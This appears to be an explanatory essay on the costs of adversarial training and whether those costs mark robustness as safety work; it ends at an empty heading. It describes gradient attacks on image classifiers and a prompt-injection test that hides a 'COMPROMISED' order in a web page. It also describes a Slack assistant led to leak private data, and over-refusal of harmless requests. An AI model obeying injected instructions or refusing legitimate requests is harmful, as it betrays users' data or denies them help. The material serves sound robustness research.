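# The costs of adversarial training and what they show about robustness as a safety property

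## Adversarial training and the three kinds of cost

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it handles such inputs better after release. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now train on known attacks in a similar way. The method makes models harder to fool, but it has also tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, require more computing time, or make models answer fewer harmless questions.

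### Two adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen on purpose to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, in whichever direction they computed would raise the network's error. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" and the altered one "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reprints the pictures.

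They explain the large effect of such a small change with arithmetic. Suppose one unit of a network adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size *m*. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*. Each shift is negligible, but a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to shift, and the effects of the shifts add up.

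An attack on a language model doesn't require such arithmetic. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave models a factual question and the text of a web page that contained the answer. They also inserted instructions into the page to output the word "COMPROMISED". A model passed if it ignored these instructions and answered the question.

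A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the two as separate problems. The main practical difference is that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, while the attacker in a prompt injection is a third party who controls a web page, an email or a file, and the user is often the victim. Zaremba and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, in which instructions posted in a public Slack channel led Slack's AI assistant to leak confidential data from private channels. Success is also easier to check for an injection, where the model either sent the email or didn't, than for a jailbreak, where someone has to judge whether the answer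 was harmful.

### The two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label. *D* is the distribution these pairs come from, though in practice a large set of training examples stands in for it. *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. 𝔼 means the average over all pairs, and "min" means that training searches for the weights that make this average as low as possible.

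Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

Here δ is the change that the attacker adds to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The "max" selects the change in Δ that raises the current model's loss the most. Training still minimizes the average loss over inputs, but the loss on each input is now the worst the attacker can cause.

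The threat model specifies Δ, the set of changes an attacker may make. The most common choice for images limits how far any single pixel value may move, written ‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε. With ε = 8/255, each value can move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Another common choice, the ℓ<sub>2</sub> limit, restricts the overall size of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. Researchers pick limits small enough that the right answer stays the same. If the adversarial loss is close to zero, practically no change in Δ fools the model, but changes outside Δ, such as rotating the picture, might still fool it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right Δ depends on the application.

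Training on randomly altered images was a poor substitute for the maximisation in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, while training on deliberately chosen changes cut it to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce a hard example. Adversarial training also slightly lowered the error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so it does not always reduce ordinary accuracy.

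### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD increases the loss when an attacker uses it. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a training image and add a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, work out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
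3. Move every pixel value one fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Project the image back into the allowed set: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, return it to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, with the original correct label.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

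where *x<sup>t</sup>* is the image after *t* steps, α is the step size, ∇<sub>x</sub>*L* is the gradient, sgn keeps only its sign (up or down), and Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 could therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108 and no further.

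Step 6 needs justification because the worst-case change shifts whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. The repetition in step 5 also matters. When they trained against a single large step instead, the network learned to handle that narrow kind of change, but it did poorly on ordinary images and had no resistance to PGD.

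### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change in Δ. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is generally intractable. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause errors on inputs where this one failed.

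Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 network against progressively stronger attacks. It classified 56.1% of pictures correctly after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

Defences that deprive the attack of a usable gradient cause worse errors. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but makes the gradient of the usual loss so small that a computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and a fragile model looks robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published network that kept 89.5% accuracy against one version of PGD and 0% against another that used a loss unaffected by such rescaling. Its developers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack.

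Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts against the model if any of the four attacks succeeds. The evaluator has no settings to tune, so poor tuning, whether careless or deliberate, cannot inflate the result. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with deterministic defences. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every weakness.

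RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and the budgets, which are 8/255 per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each model it lists clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unattacked inputs, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If another attack lowers robust accuracy further, it reports that figure in a separate column. The maintainers exclude models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimisation while answering, because these features often defeat standard attacks without adding real robustness. The leaderboard therefore mainly records robustness gained during training and provides little information about defences that use extra computation on each query.

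Some researchers doubt that the benchmark resembles any real threat. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors spot AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 almost perfectly, so a deployed system could reject the altered images. This objection is weakened by the later success of newer attacks against earlier detectors of adversarial images, which Rando and colleagues recall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses milder attacks for its main comparison because AutoAttack pushes nearly every model without robust training below 10% accuracy, though it still describes AutoAttack as an important benchmark. A common measure of the costs of robust training has to be the same for everyone and hard to cheat, but it does not have to resemble a real attack.

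### From pixels to prompts

Zaremba and colleagues write the adversarial objective in a form that also fits text. The attacker picks a transformation *t* from a set *T* of transformations that leave the right answer unchanged, and training minimises the average of the worst loss over *T*. For images, *T* is simply every shift of up to 8/255, but nobody can write down *T* for prompts, because an attacker may recast a request as a role-play, spread it over several turns, bury it under hundreds of examples or append a string of gibberish. A developer with a safety policy can judge whether a given rewording still deserves a refusal, but has no efficient way to search all the rewordings in advance. Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to "whack-a-mole", because developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones.

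Rando and colleagues argue that the limit is missing because the goal is different. For a classifier, the correct output depends on the picture, so replacing a cat picture with a dog picture is not an attack, and a measure of closeness is needed to rule it out. A language model should never give certain kinds of help whatever the prompt says, so an attacker may use any prompt. They also argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent, in reply to the view that defense should be easier when the model only has to avoid one kind of output.

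Attacks on language models are also harder to find. Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by 2/255 and follow the gradient. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) observe that skilled people still outperform automated attacks on language models, and that those attacks often fail even against undefended models. By contrast, a good attack on images breaks almost any undefended model. They conclude that current tests probably overstate how robust language models are. A robustness figure for a chatbot is therefore a looser upper bound than a RobustBench score, which matters when judging claims that a language model became robust at little cost.

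### What robustness costs, and who pays

**Lost accuracy or ability.** Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The accuracy gap is the clean accuracy of a robust model minus that of a comparable model trained without attacks, here about −8 percentage points. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the average size of the gap on four RobustBench leaderboards between 3.5 and 17.5 points when robust and ordinary models share the same or a similar architecture. For language models, the equivalent is a lower score on tests of knowledge or reasoning. The loss affects every user's ordinary inputs, including those of the great majority whom nobody is attacking. For the business that deploys the model, Bunzel lists more errors, a worse user experience and possibly lost revenue.

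**Extra computation.** Seven steps of PGD require seven additional forward and backward passes through the network before each weight update, which multiplies the cost of training. Tsipras and colleagues add that robust training may need more data. The network may also have to be bigger: Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class. The developer pays for all of this once per model. Extra computation at answering time recurs with every query, adding to the developer's server costs or to the user's price and waiting time. Zaremba and colleagues studied the use of this computation for robustness in OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, and used no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

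**Lost helpfulness.** Unlike an image classifier, which has to name some class, a language model can decline to answer. Rando and colleagues note that a defence can trivially make a model safe and useless by having it refuse every request. The realistic version is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. This differs from lost ability because the model may still be able to do the task. An exam-style test of knowledge can therefore miss over-refusal entirely, so evaluators need a separate set of harmless requests. Over-refusal harms people whose legitimate questions resemble forbidden ones, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. It also harms the developer if those people switch to a competitor.

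Some researchers infer from these costs that robustness is distinct from general capability and that developers will not provide it by default. Does the evidence support that inference, and how much of it still holds when later work reduces the costs?

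## The argument that cost marks robustness as safety work

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that AI capabilities and AI alignment (making AI act as people intend) are "almost the same thing", and that deep learning was going to solve all of these problems. A user posted the remarks on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI risk, as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. One commenter partly agreed with Altman, gave robustness as an example of safety work that also improves capabilities, and thought it would be a mistake to avoid such work. Another replied that most research on adversarial robustness does not improve general capabilities.

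The second commenter is apparently Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher. The comment's list of general capabilities repeats, almost word for word, a list in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* by Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022). Taken together, the comment and the paper give this argument about image classifiers:

1. Safety researchers should work where they can improve safety by more than the rest of the field would have improved it anyway.
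2. The rest of the field works on whatever raises general capabilities, meaning broadly useful abilities. For image classifiers the main measure of these is accuracy on ImageNet, because it tracks performance on so many other visual tasks.
3. Making a classifier more robust lowers its ImageNet accuracy and improves only measures of robustness.
4. The rest of the field will therefore leave this work undone, and safety researchers should do it.

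Hendrycks also considered the reverse case, in which robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy. Capabilities researchers would then "flood in" and safety researchers should move on to other problems. On this view, whether a topic counts as safety research depends on experimental results and can change from one year to the next.

The four steps assume that robustness matters for safety, which Hendrycks and Mazeika argue separately. Developers may one day train a powerful AI system to earn high scores from a second model that stands in for human judgement. Training would then search for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that exploits the second model's mistakes, much as PGD searches for pixel changes that a classifier gets wrong. Unless the second model withstands that search, the powerful system learns to fool it instead of doing what people want.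 Robustness would matter for this reason even if it had no cost, so the cost bears only on who needs to do the work.

### Capability gained as a side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a rise in general capabilities that comes as a by-product of safety research. In their example, a researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some safety measure. Model B improves only the safety score, while model C improves both safety and general capabilities. The invented figures below apply their example to robustness and add a row for adversarial training.

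| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 80% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 30% |
| C | 88% | 30% |
| A after adversarial training | 72% | 45% |

A paper that reported only robust accuracy would present B and C as equally good. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because they think extra capability can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to use it for harm, so C's overall effect is more uncertain than B's. They want safety researchers to measure both columns and to show differential progress, meaning that safety improved more than general capabilities did.

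B passes this test even though it does not reduce accuracy, because the argument requires only that there be no capability gain. A loss of accuracy is strong evidence that there was none.

Some methods fail the test even though they make models more robust. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it is trained on a specific task. Pretraining improves several measures of robustness, but developers already use it because it also makes models more accurate.

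Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire for judging a paper's effect on extreme risks, and filled it in for Mądry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training. They count the method's drawbacks both in its favor and against it. They write that it lowers clean accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive, and conclude that it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. But they also tick a box for methods that trade off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness. In their guidance, they treat a method that is highly sensitive to competitive pressure as probably not viable "without firm regulations to require it". They add that most practical image classification is done without adversarial training because of its drawbacks.

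The two answers are consistent, because one is about how the research affects the field's knowledge and the other is about whether anyone will use the result. But they do rule out treating the cost as a merit. Hendrycks and Mazeika elsewhere urge researchers to limit how much safety features reduce capability, so that future developers include more of them. By their own account, adversarial training would be better for safety if it reduced capability less.

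### Distinct, costly, neglected

People who cite the cost of robustness as a sign that it is safety work tend to run three claims together:

- Robustness is distinct: a model's capability scores do not predict how well it withstands attacks.
- Robustness is costly: getting more of it lowers something else that developers or users want.
- Robustness is neglected: developers will not supply enough of it unless someone prompts them.

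Hendrycks and a co-author touch on all three in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They write that general progress in capabilities "barely" helps adversarial robustness, which is the claim of distinctness. They also say that adversarial training dramatically reduces the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers, and list this cost among the criticisms of the research area. But they give the problem only one dot out of three for neglectedness, because many researchers already study it. By their count, one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on detecting anomalous inputs had just over 1,000.

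That rating measures neglect by researchers. Developers can still leave a method out of their products even when many academics study it. The post also names neglected areas within the field. Academics seldom study robustness in large systems because they lack the computing power, and few people work on attacks whose form nobody has specified in advance.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false.

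A property can be distinct from accuracy even if improving it doesn't reduce accuracy and developers don't neglect it. Calibration is an example. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which higher accuracy doesn't guarantee. Suppose a classifier reports 99% confidence on answers of which only 80% are correct. An engineer can rescale the confidence figures without changing any answers, so accuracy stays the same. A company that sells forecasts has an obvious reason to do this.

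A property can be costly without being distinct from capability or neglected. Suppose three classifiers have clean accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and robust accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40%, so capability predicts robustness perfectly. Suppose also that adversarial training would add 20 points of robust accuracy to any of them and take away 5 points of clean accuracy. Buyers who run a payment service that loses money whenever someone fools the classifier may gladly accept that trade, so robustness need not be neglected. A strong correlation between capability and robustness across models would not show that a model can be made more robust without losing clean accuracy, because it doesn't measure the effect of changing one model's training.

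Neglect can also occur on its own. Suppose more capable chatbots reliably leak less private information, but all of them still leak some, and a change of settings with no downside would stop the leaks. If the people whose information leaks are not customers, no customer complains and the developer may never make the change.

Even all three together do not make a property valuable for safety. Training a classifier to recognise photographic negatives, for example, might well reduce its accuracy on normal photographs, and that accuracy might be a poor predictor of its success on negatives. Hardly any developer would do this training unprompted, but it would make nobody safer. The case for robustness depends on there being attackers, or systems under training that act like attackers, whose success would do serious harm.

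The only real dependence among the claims is between distinctness and neglect. If robustness rose with capability quickly enough to keep up with attackers, developers would supply it without trying or being prompted. Evidence that robustness is not distinct from capability is therefore also some evidence that developers would not neglect it, but only if the robustness that comes with capability is enough.

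### Commercial value and general capability

In the LessWrong thread, the commenter who had cited robustness as a mixed case objected to Hendrycks's description of it. The commenter argued that unreliability keeps machine-learning systems out of many applications, so any work that makes practical systems more robust also makes AI products more valuable, which speeds up AI development.

Hendrycks replied that he does not equate general capability with commercial value. He granted that safety work might bring dangerous AI slightly closer, because companies are more likely to deploy a system that people regard as safe. But he thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also argued that the objection would count against any public discussion of AI risk, since that draws attention to AI and might attract investment.

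This reply is convincing for image classifiers, because ImageNet accuracy is a definite number and it fell in the experiments he had in mind. The boundary between safety and general capabilities is harder to draw for language models. The list of general capabilities that Hendrycks uses includes efficiency, helpfulness and "executing clear instructions", so extra computation and over-refusal both count as losses of capability. But Zaremba and colleagues ran a test in which they hid an order inside a web page, and a model that ignored the order and answered the user's question had executed a clear instruction. Resistance to prompt injection is therefore partly a general capability by Hendrycks's list. Resistance to jailbreaks is easier to classify as a safety gain, because the model succeeds by declining to help.

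*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* allows for an exception in text. Hendrycks and his co-author report that training text models on automated attacks does little for their general capabilities, but that training on examples people wrote to fool a model seems to improve those capabilities. If that holds for current systems, some robustness training for chatbots would resemble model C more than model B.

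Hendrycks's reply also weakens his wider argument. To separate value from capability, he accepts that safety can be commercially valuable, which gives developers a reason to supply it to customers who value it. The loss of accuracy may still outweigh that reason, and those customers may not be the people whom attacks harm. A fall in ImageNet accuracy does not settle either question, because both are about markets.

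### How much capability gain is acceptable

The same critic also rejected the aim of avoiding capability gains altogether. He or she would rather have ten units of safety and one unit of capability than one unit of safety and no capability, where a unit is something that takes a similar amount of labour to discover. The critic proposed judging research by

$$\text{value} = S - X \cdot A$$

where *S* is the progress in safety, *A* is how much the work speeds up the arrival of powerful AI, and *X* is the rate at which one should trade the one against the other. If one unit of capability counts as one unit of *A*, the mixed project is worth 10 − *X* and the pure one is worth 1. The mixed project wins whenever *X* is below 9. A strict ratio of safety to capability would always favour the pure project, whose ratio is infinite, however little safety it produced.

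Hendrycks accepted that the underlying goal is a better balance, not zero capability gain, but he thought researchers who aim directly at the balance will make bad decisions. He drew on moral philosophy's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines which outcomes are best, and a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. A company might forbid its buyers to accept any gift from suppliers, even though some gifts do no harm, because buyers who judged each gift for themselves would judge in their own favour. Hendrycks saw a similar temptation in AI research, where making models more capable brings large rewards. So he wanted safety researchers to aim for minimal capability gains and measure whether they had achieved this.

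His example was InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI's alignment researchers trained on people's ratings of its answers. He blamed this work for hastening ChatGPT's arrival and so intensifying competition with Google. The critic mostly blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free and to everyone. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention.

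The disagreement depends on the sizes of *X* and *A*, and neither side had good estimates. The critic guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects on capability, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He called this a rough argument made without looking at particular cases. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal for a project on this question, reports no thorough attempt to answer it. Its author also worries that researchers believe whatever lets them continue their work, which somewhat supports Hendrycks's preference for a simple rule.

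Adversarial training of image classifiers satisfies either standard, since it produces no capability gain to subtract. But under the formula, its loss of accuracy earns no extra credit. The loss does not slow down the rest of the field, because developers who dislike it can leave the method out, so *A* stays at about zero. Each developer who leaves the method out also reduces *S*, since a defence protects only the systems that contain it. So even on the critic's terms, the loss of accuracy counts against adversarial training.

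### The case that robustness will keep lagging

If capable systems became robust on their own, Altman's view would make the dispute unimportant. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued against relying on this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The paper's central claim is that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average-case performance, even in systems that outperform people.

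The main evidence comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. They chose Go because they expected success there to be difficult. Go is a zero-sum game, so the whole purpose of KataGo's training is to withstand an opponent. KataGo also searches through possible continuations before it moves, which should help it notice a trap. Search helped against an early adversary, but a later one won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions, far more than the 2,048 at which it is already strongly superhuman.

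This is good evidence that a system can be highly skilled on average and still have a serious weakness, and so that capability does not guarantee robustness. It doesn't show that capability and robustness are unrelated. In its essay, FAR.AI acknowledges that capability often improves robustness, citing the benefits of pretraining for image classifiers. It also considers the possibility that current systems are easy to exploit because they are less intelligent than they look, in which case better systems might lose many of these weaknesses. Evidence from one Go program cannot establish whether the gap between average and worst-case performance shrinks as systems improve, or whether capability scores predict robustness across many models.

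FAR.AI also speaks of a "robustness tax", the accuracy that developers give up to make a model harder to fool, so it accepts the claims about both cost and distinctness. It is closer to the sceptics on neglect, because it describes adversarial robustness as a field that has received a great deal of attention and made only modest progress. It also expects the economic incentive to fix the problem to grow as companies deploy profitable but vulnerable systems, and thinks spending might eventually rival the world's current spending on information security.

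In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, meaning AI that reshapes the economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counts robustness as solved if attackers can no longer practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophes. These forecasts are subjective judgements, made before the release of models that reason at length before they answer. Still, they point to a version of the neglect claim that a growing market would not refute. Developers might eventually supply robustness, but too late, because the systems that help to build and check transformative AI would be vulnerable in the meantime.

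### Evidence for and against each claim

Results that seem to show robustness with little downside are easy to misread. The defence may only have been tested against a weak attack. Or extra training data and computation may have restored the model's clean accuracy, in which case its users no longer lose accuracy but its developer spends more on training.

| Claim | Observations that would support it | Observations that would undercut it |
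|---|---|---|
| Distinct | More capable models are no harder to fool under equally strong attacks. Robust accuracy rises more slowly than clean accuracy as models and datasets grow. | Capability scores predict most of the difference in robustness between models, including models without special robustness training. More capable models also resist new attacks designed against them. |
| Costly | A proof shows that no model can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on realistic data. An accuracy gap remains when robust and ordinary models have the same data, size and computing budget. Stronger safeguards block more harmless requests. | Robust training leaves ordinary ability unchanged or improves it, and the robustness survives strong attacks. The extra computation is a small share of what the developer already spends. |
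| Neglected | Developers leave effective and affordable defences unused. Equally capable models from competing developers differ widely in robustness. Developers improve their defences only after a law, a scandal or outside testing. | Developers pay for robustness with no rule requiring it. Customers choose products for their resistance to attack. Defences reach products before serious harm occurs. |

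## Proofs that robustness and accuracy can conflict, and when they need not

A proof that no classifier can be both accurate and robust would be the strongest support for the claim that robustness reduces accuracy, because no later invention could remove the trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues gave such a proof in 2018 for an artificial task they designed. Later researchers replied that real images may lack the property the proof depends on. They attributed the accuracy lost in practice to a shortage of training data or to how researchers define robustness.

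### A task where every accurate classifier is fragile

The classifier has to guess a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from *d* + 1 numbers called features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature is strong and matches the label with probability *p*, say 95%. The other *d* features are weak. Each comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a tiny mean, which is η when the label is +1 and −η when it is −1.

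Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also centres on 0.03 or −0.03, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its centre is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time, making it easily more accurate than the strong feature.

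Now suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06. For an input with label +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature. Their average now centres on −0.03, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the strong feature's sign, because that feature would have to move from 1 past 0.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer classifier escapes this problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

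$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The proof relies on attacked inputs resembling ordinary ones. In a share *p* of inputs, called agreeing inputs here, the strong feature points to the same label as the weak ones. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, are conflicting inputs. If the classifier's error rate is α on agreeing inputs and β on conflicting ones, its clean error is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β.

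The attacker shifts the weak features by the distance between the two bell curves and leaves the strong feature alone. An attacked agreeing input then looks just like an unattacked conflicting input with the opposite label. Because the classifier can't distinguish them, its accuracy on attacked agreeing inputs equals its error rate on unattacked conflicting ones. Its robust accuracy against this attacker is therefore *p*β + (1 − *p*)α.

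With *p* = 0.95 and a clean error of 1%, the classifier does best under attack if all its errors are on conflicting inputs. These make up 5% of the total, so it can get a fifth of them wrong. After the attack, 95% of inputs look like conflicting ones, and the classifier gets a fifth of those right, for an accuracy of 19%.

More data would not help, because the bound also applies to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly. Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed how training affects a simple linear classifier on this task, assuming slightly more informative weak features and *p* of at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and clean and robust accuracy both equal *p*. In this task, then, training only for accuracy produces almost no robustness, and training for robustness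 lowers clean accuracy.

### Fragile features in real photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for features similar to these weak ones in real pictures. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the attacker's worst allowed change, and non-robust if the attacker can remove or reverse the correlation.

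Their main experiment had four steps.

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training picture, perhaps of a dog, and pick a class at random, perhaps "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly, until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on the result, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

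A classifier trained on the new set reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original pictures and 10% expected from guessing, even though the new labels look random to a person. A second, harder version gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog was labelled "cat". A classifier that learned the visible shapes from this set would mislabel dogs in the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures and help to identify them.

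Ilyas and colleagues also built images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness.

These experiments suggest that adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops a network from using information that does predict the label. The main experiment may not isolate that information cleanly, however. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that visible features leaked into the randomly labelled version and account for a small part of its accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since the original experiment extracted them from models trained on labelled pictures.

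Even if fragile features are useful, robustness and accuracy need not conflict. In the artificial task, the weak features carry information about the label that the strong feature lacks. But if robust features determine the label by themselves, a classifier can ignore the fragile ones without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task of this kind, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robustness in that task is distinct from accuracy but does not reduce it, a possibility that *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) builds into its definitions.

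### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary, where its answer switches.

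Adversarial training raised the natural error of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 4.8% to 12.7%. It cut the boundary error from 94.4% to 41.5%, based on the robust accuracies that Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) list for ordinary and adversarial training in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't show that one part has to rise when the other falls. Both can be zero if the classes are far enough apart. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the classes touch, with the line from 0 to 1 divided into strips of width ε that have alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error and a robust error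 of 50%.

They built a training method, TRADES, on the split:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x),y)\;+\;\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for an input *x*, and *x′* is any altered version of *x* within the budget. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*), which pushes the boundary away from the data. Standard adversarial training instead compares *f*(*x′*) with the correct label. The second term in TRADES needs no label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

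The weight 1/λ sets the exchange rate between the two goals. With a fairly small network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got these results:

| Weight on robustness (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Robust accuracy rose by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost between the first two settings, but by only about one between the last two. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The trade-off therefore varies a great deal with the task, and these figures come from one training method, so they do not set a limit on what other methods could achieve.

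### Whether the definition creates the conflict

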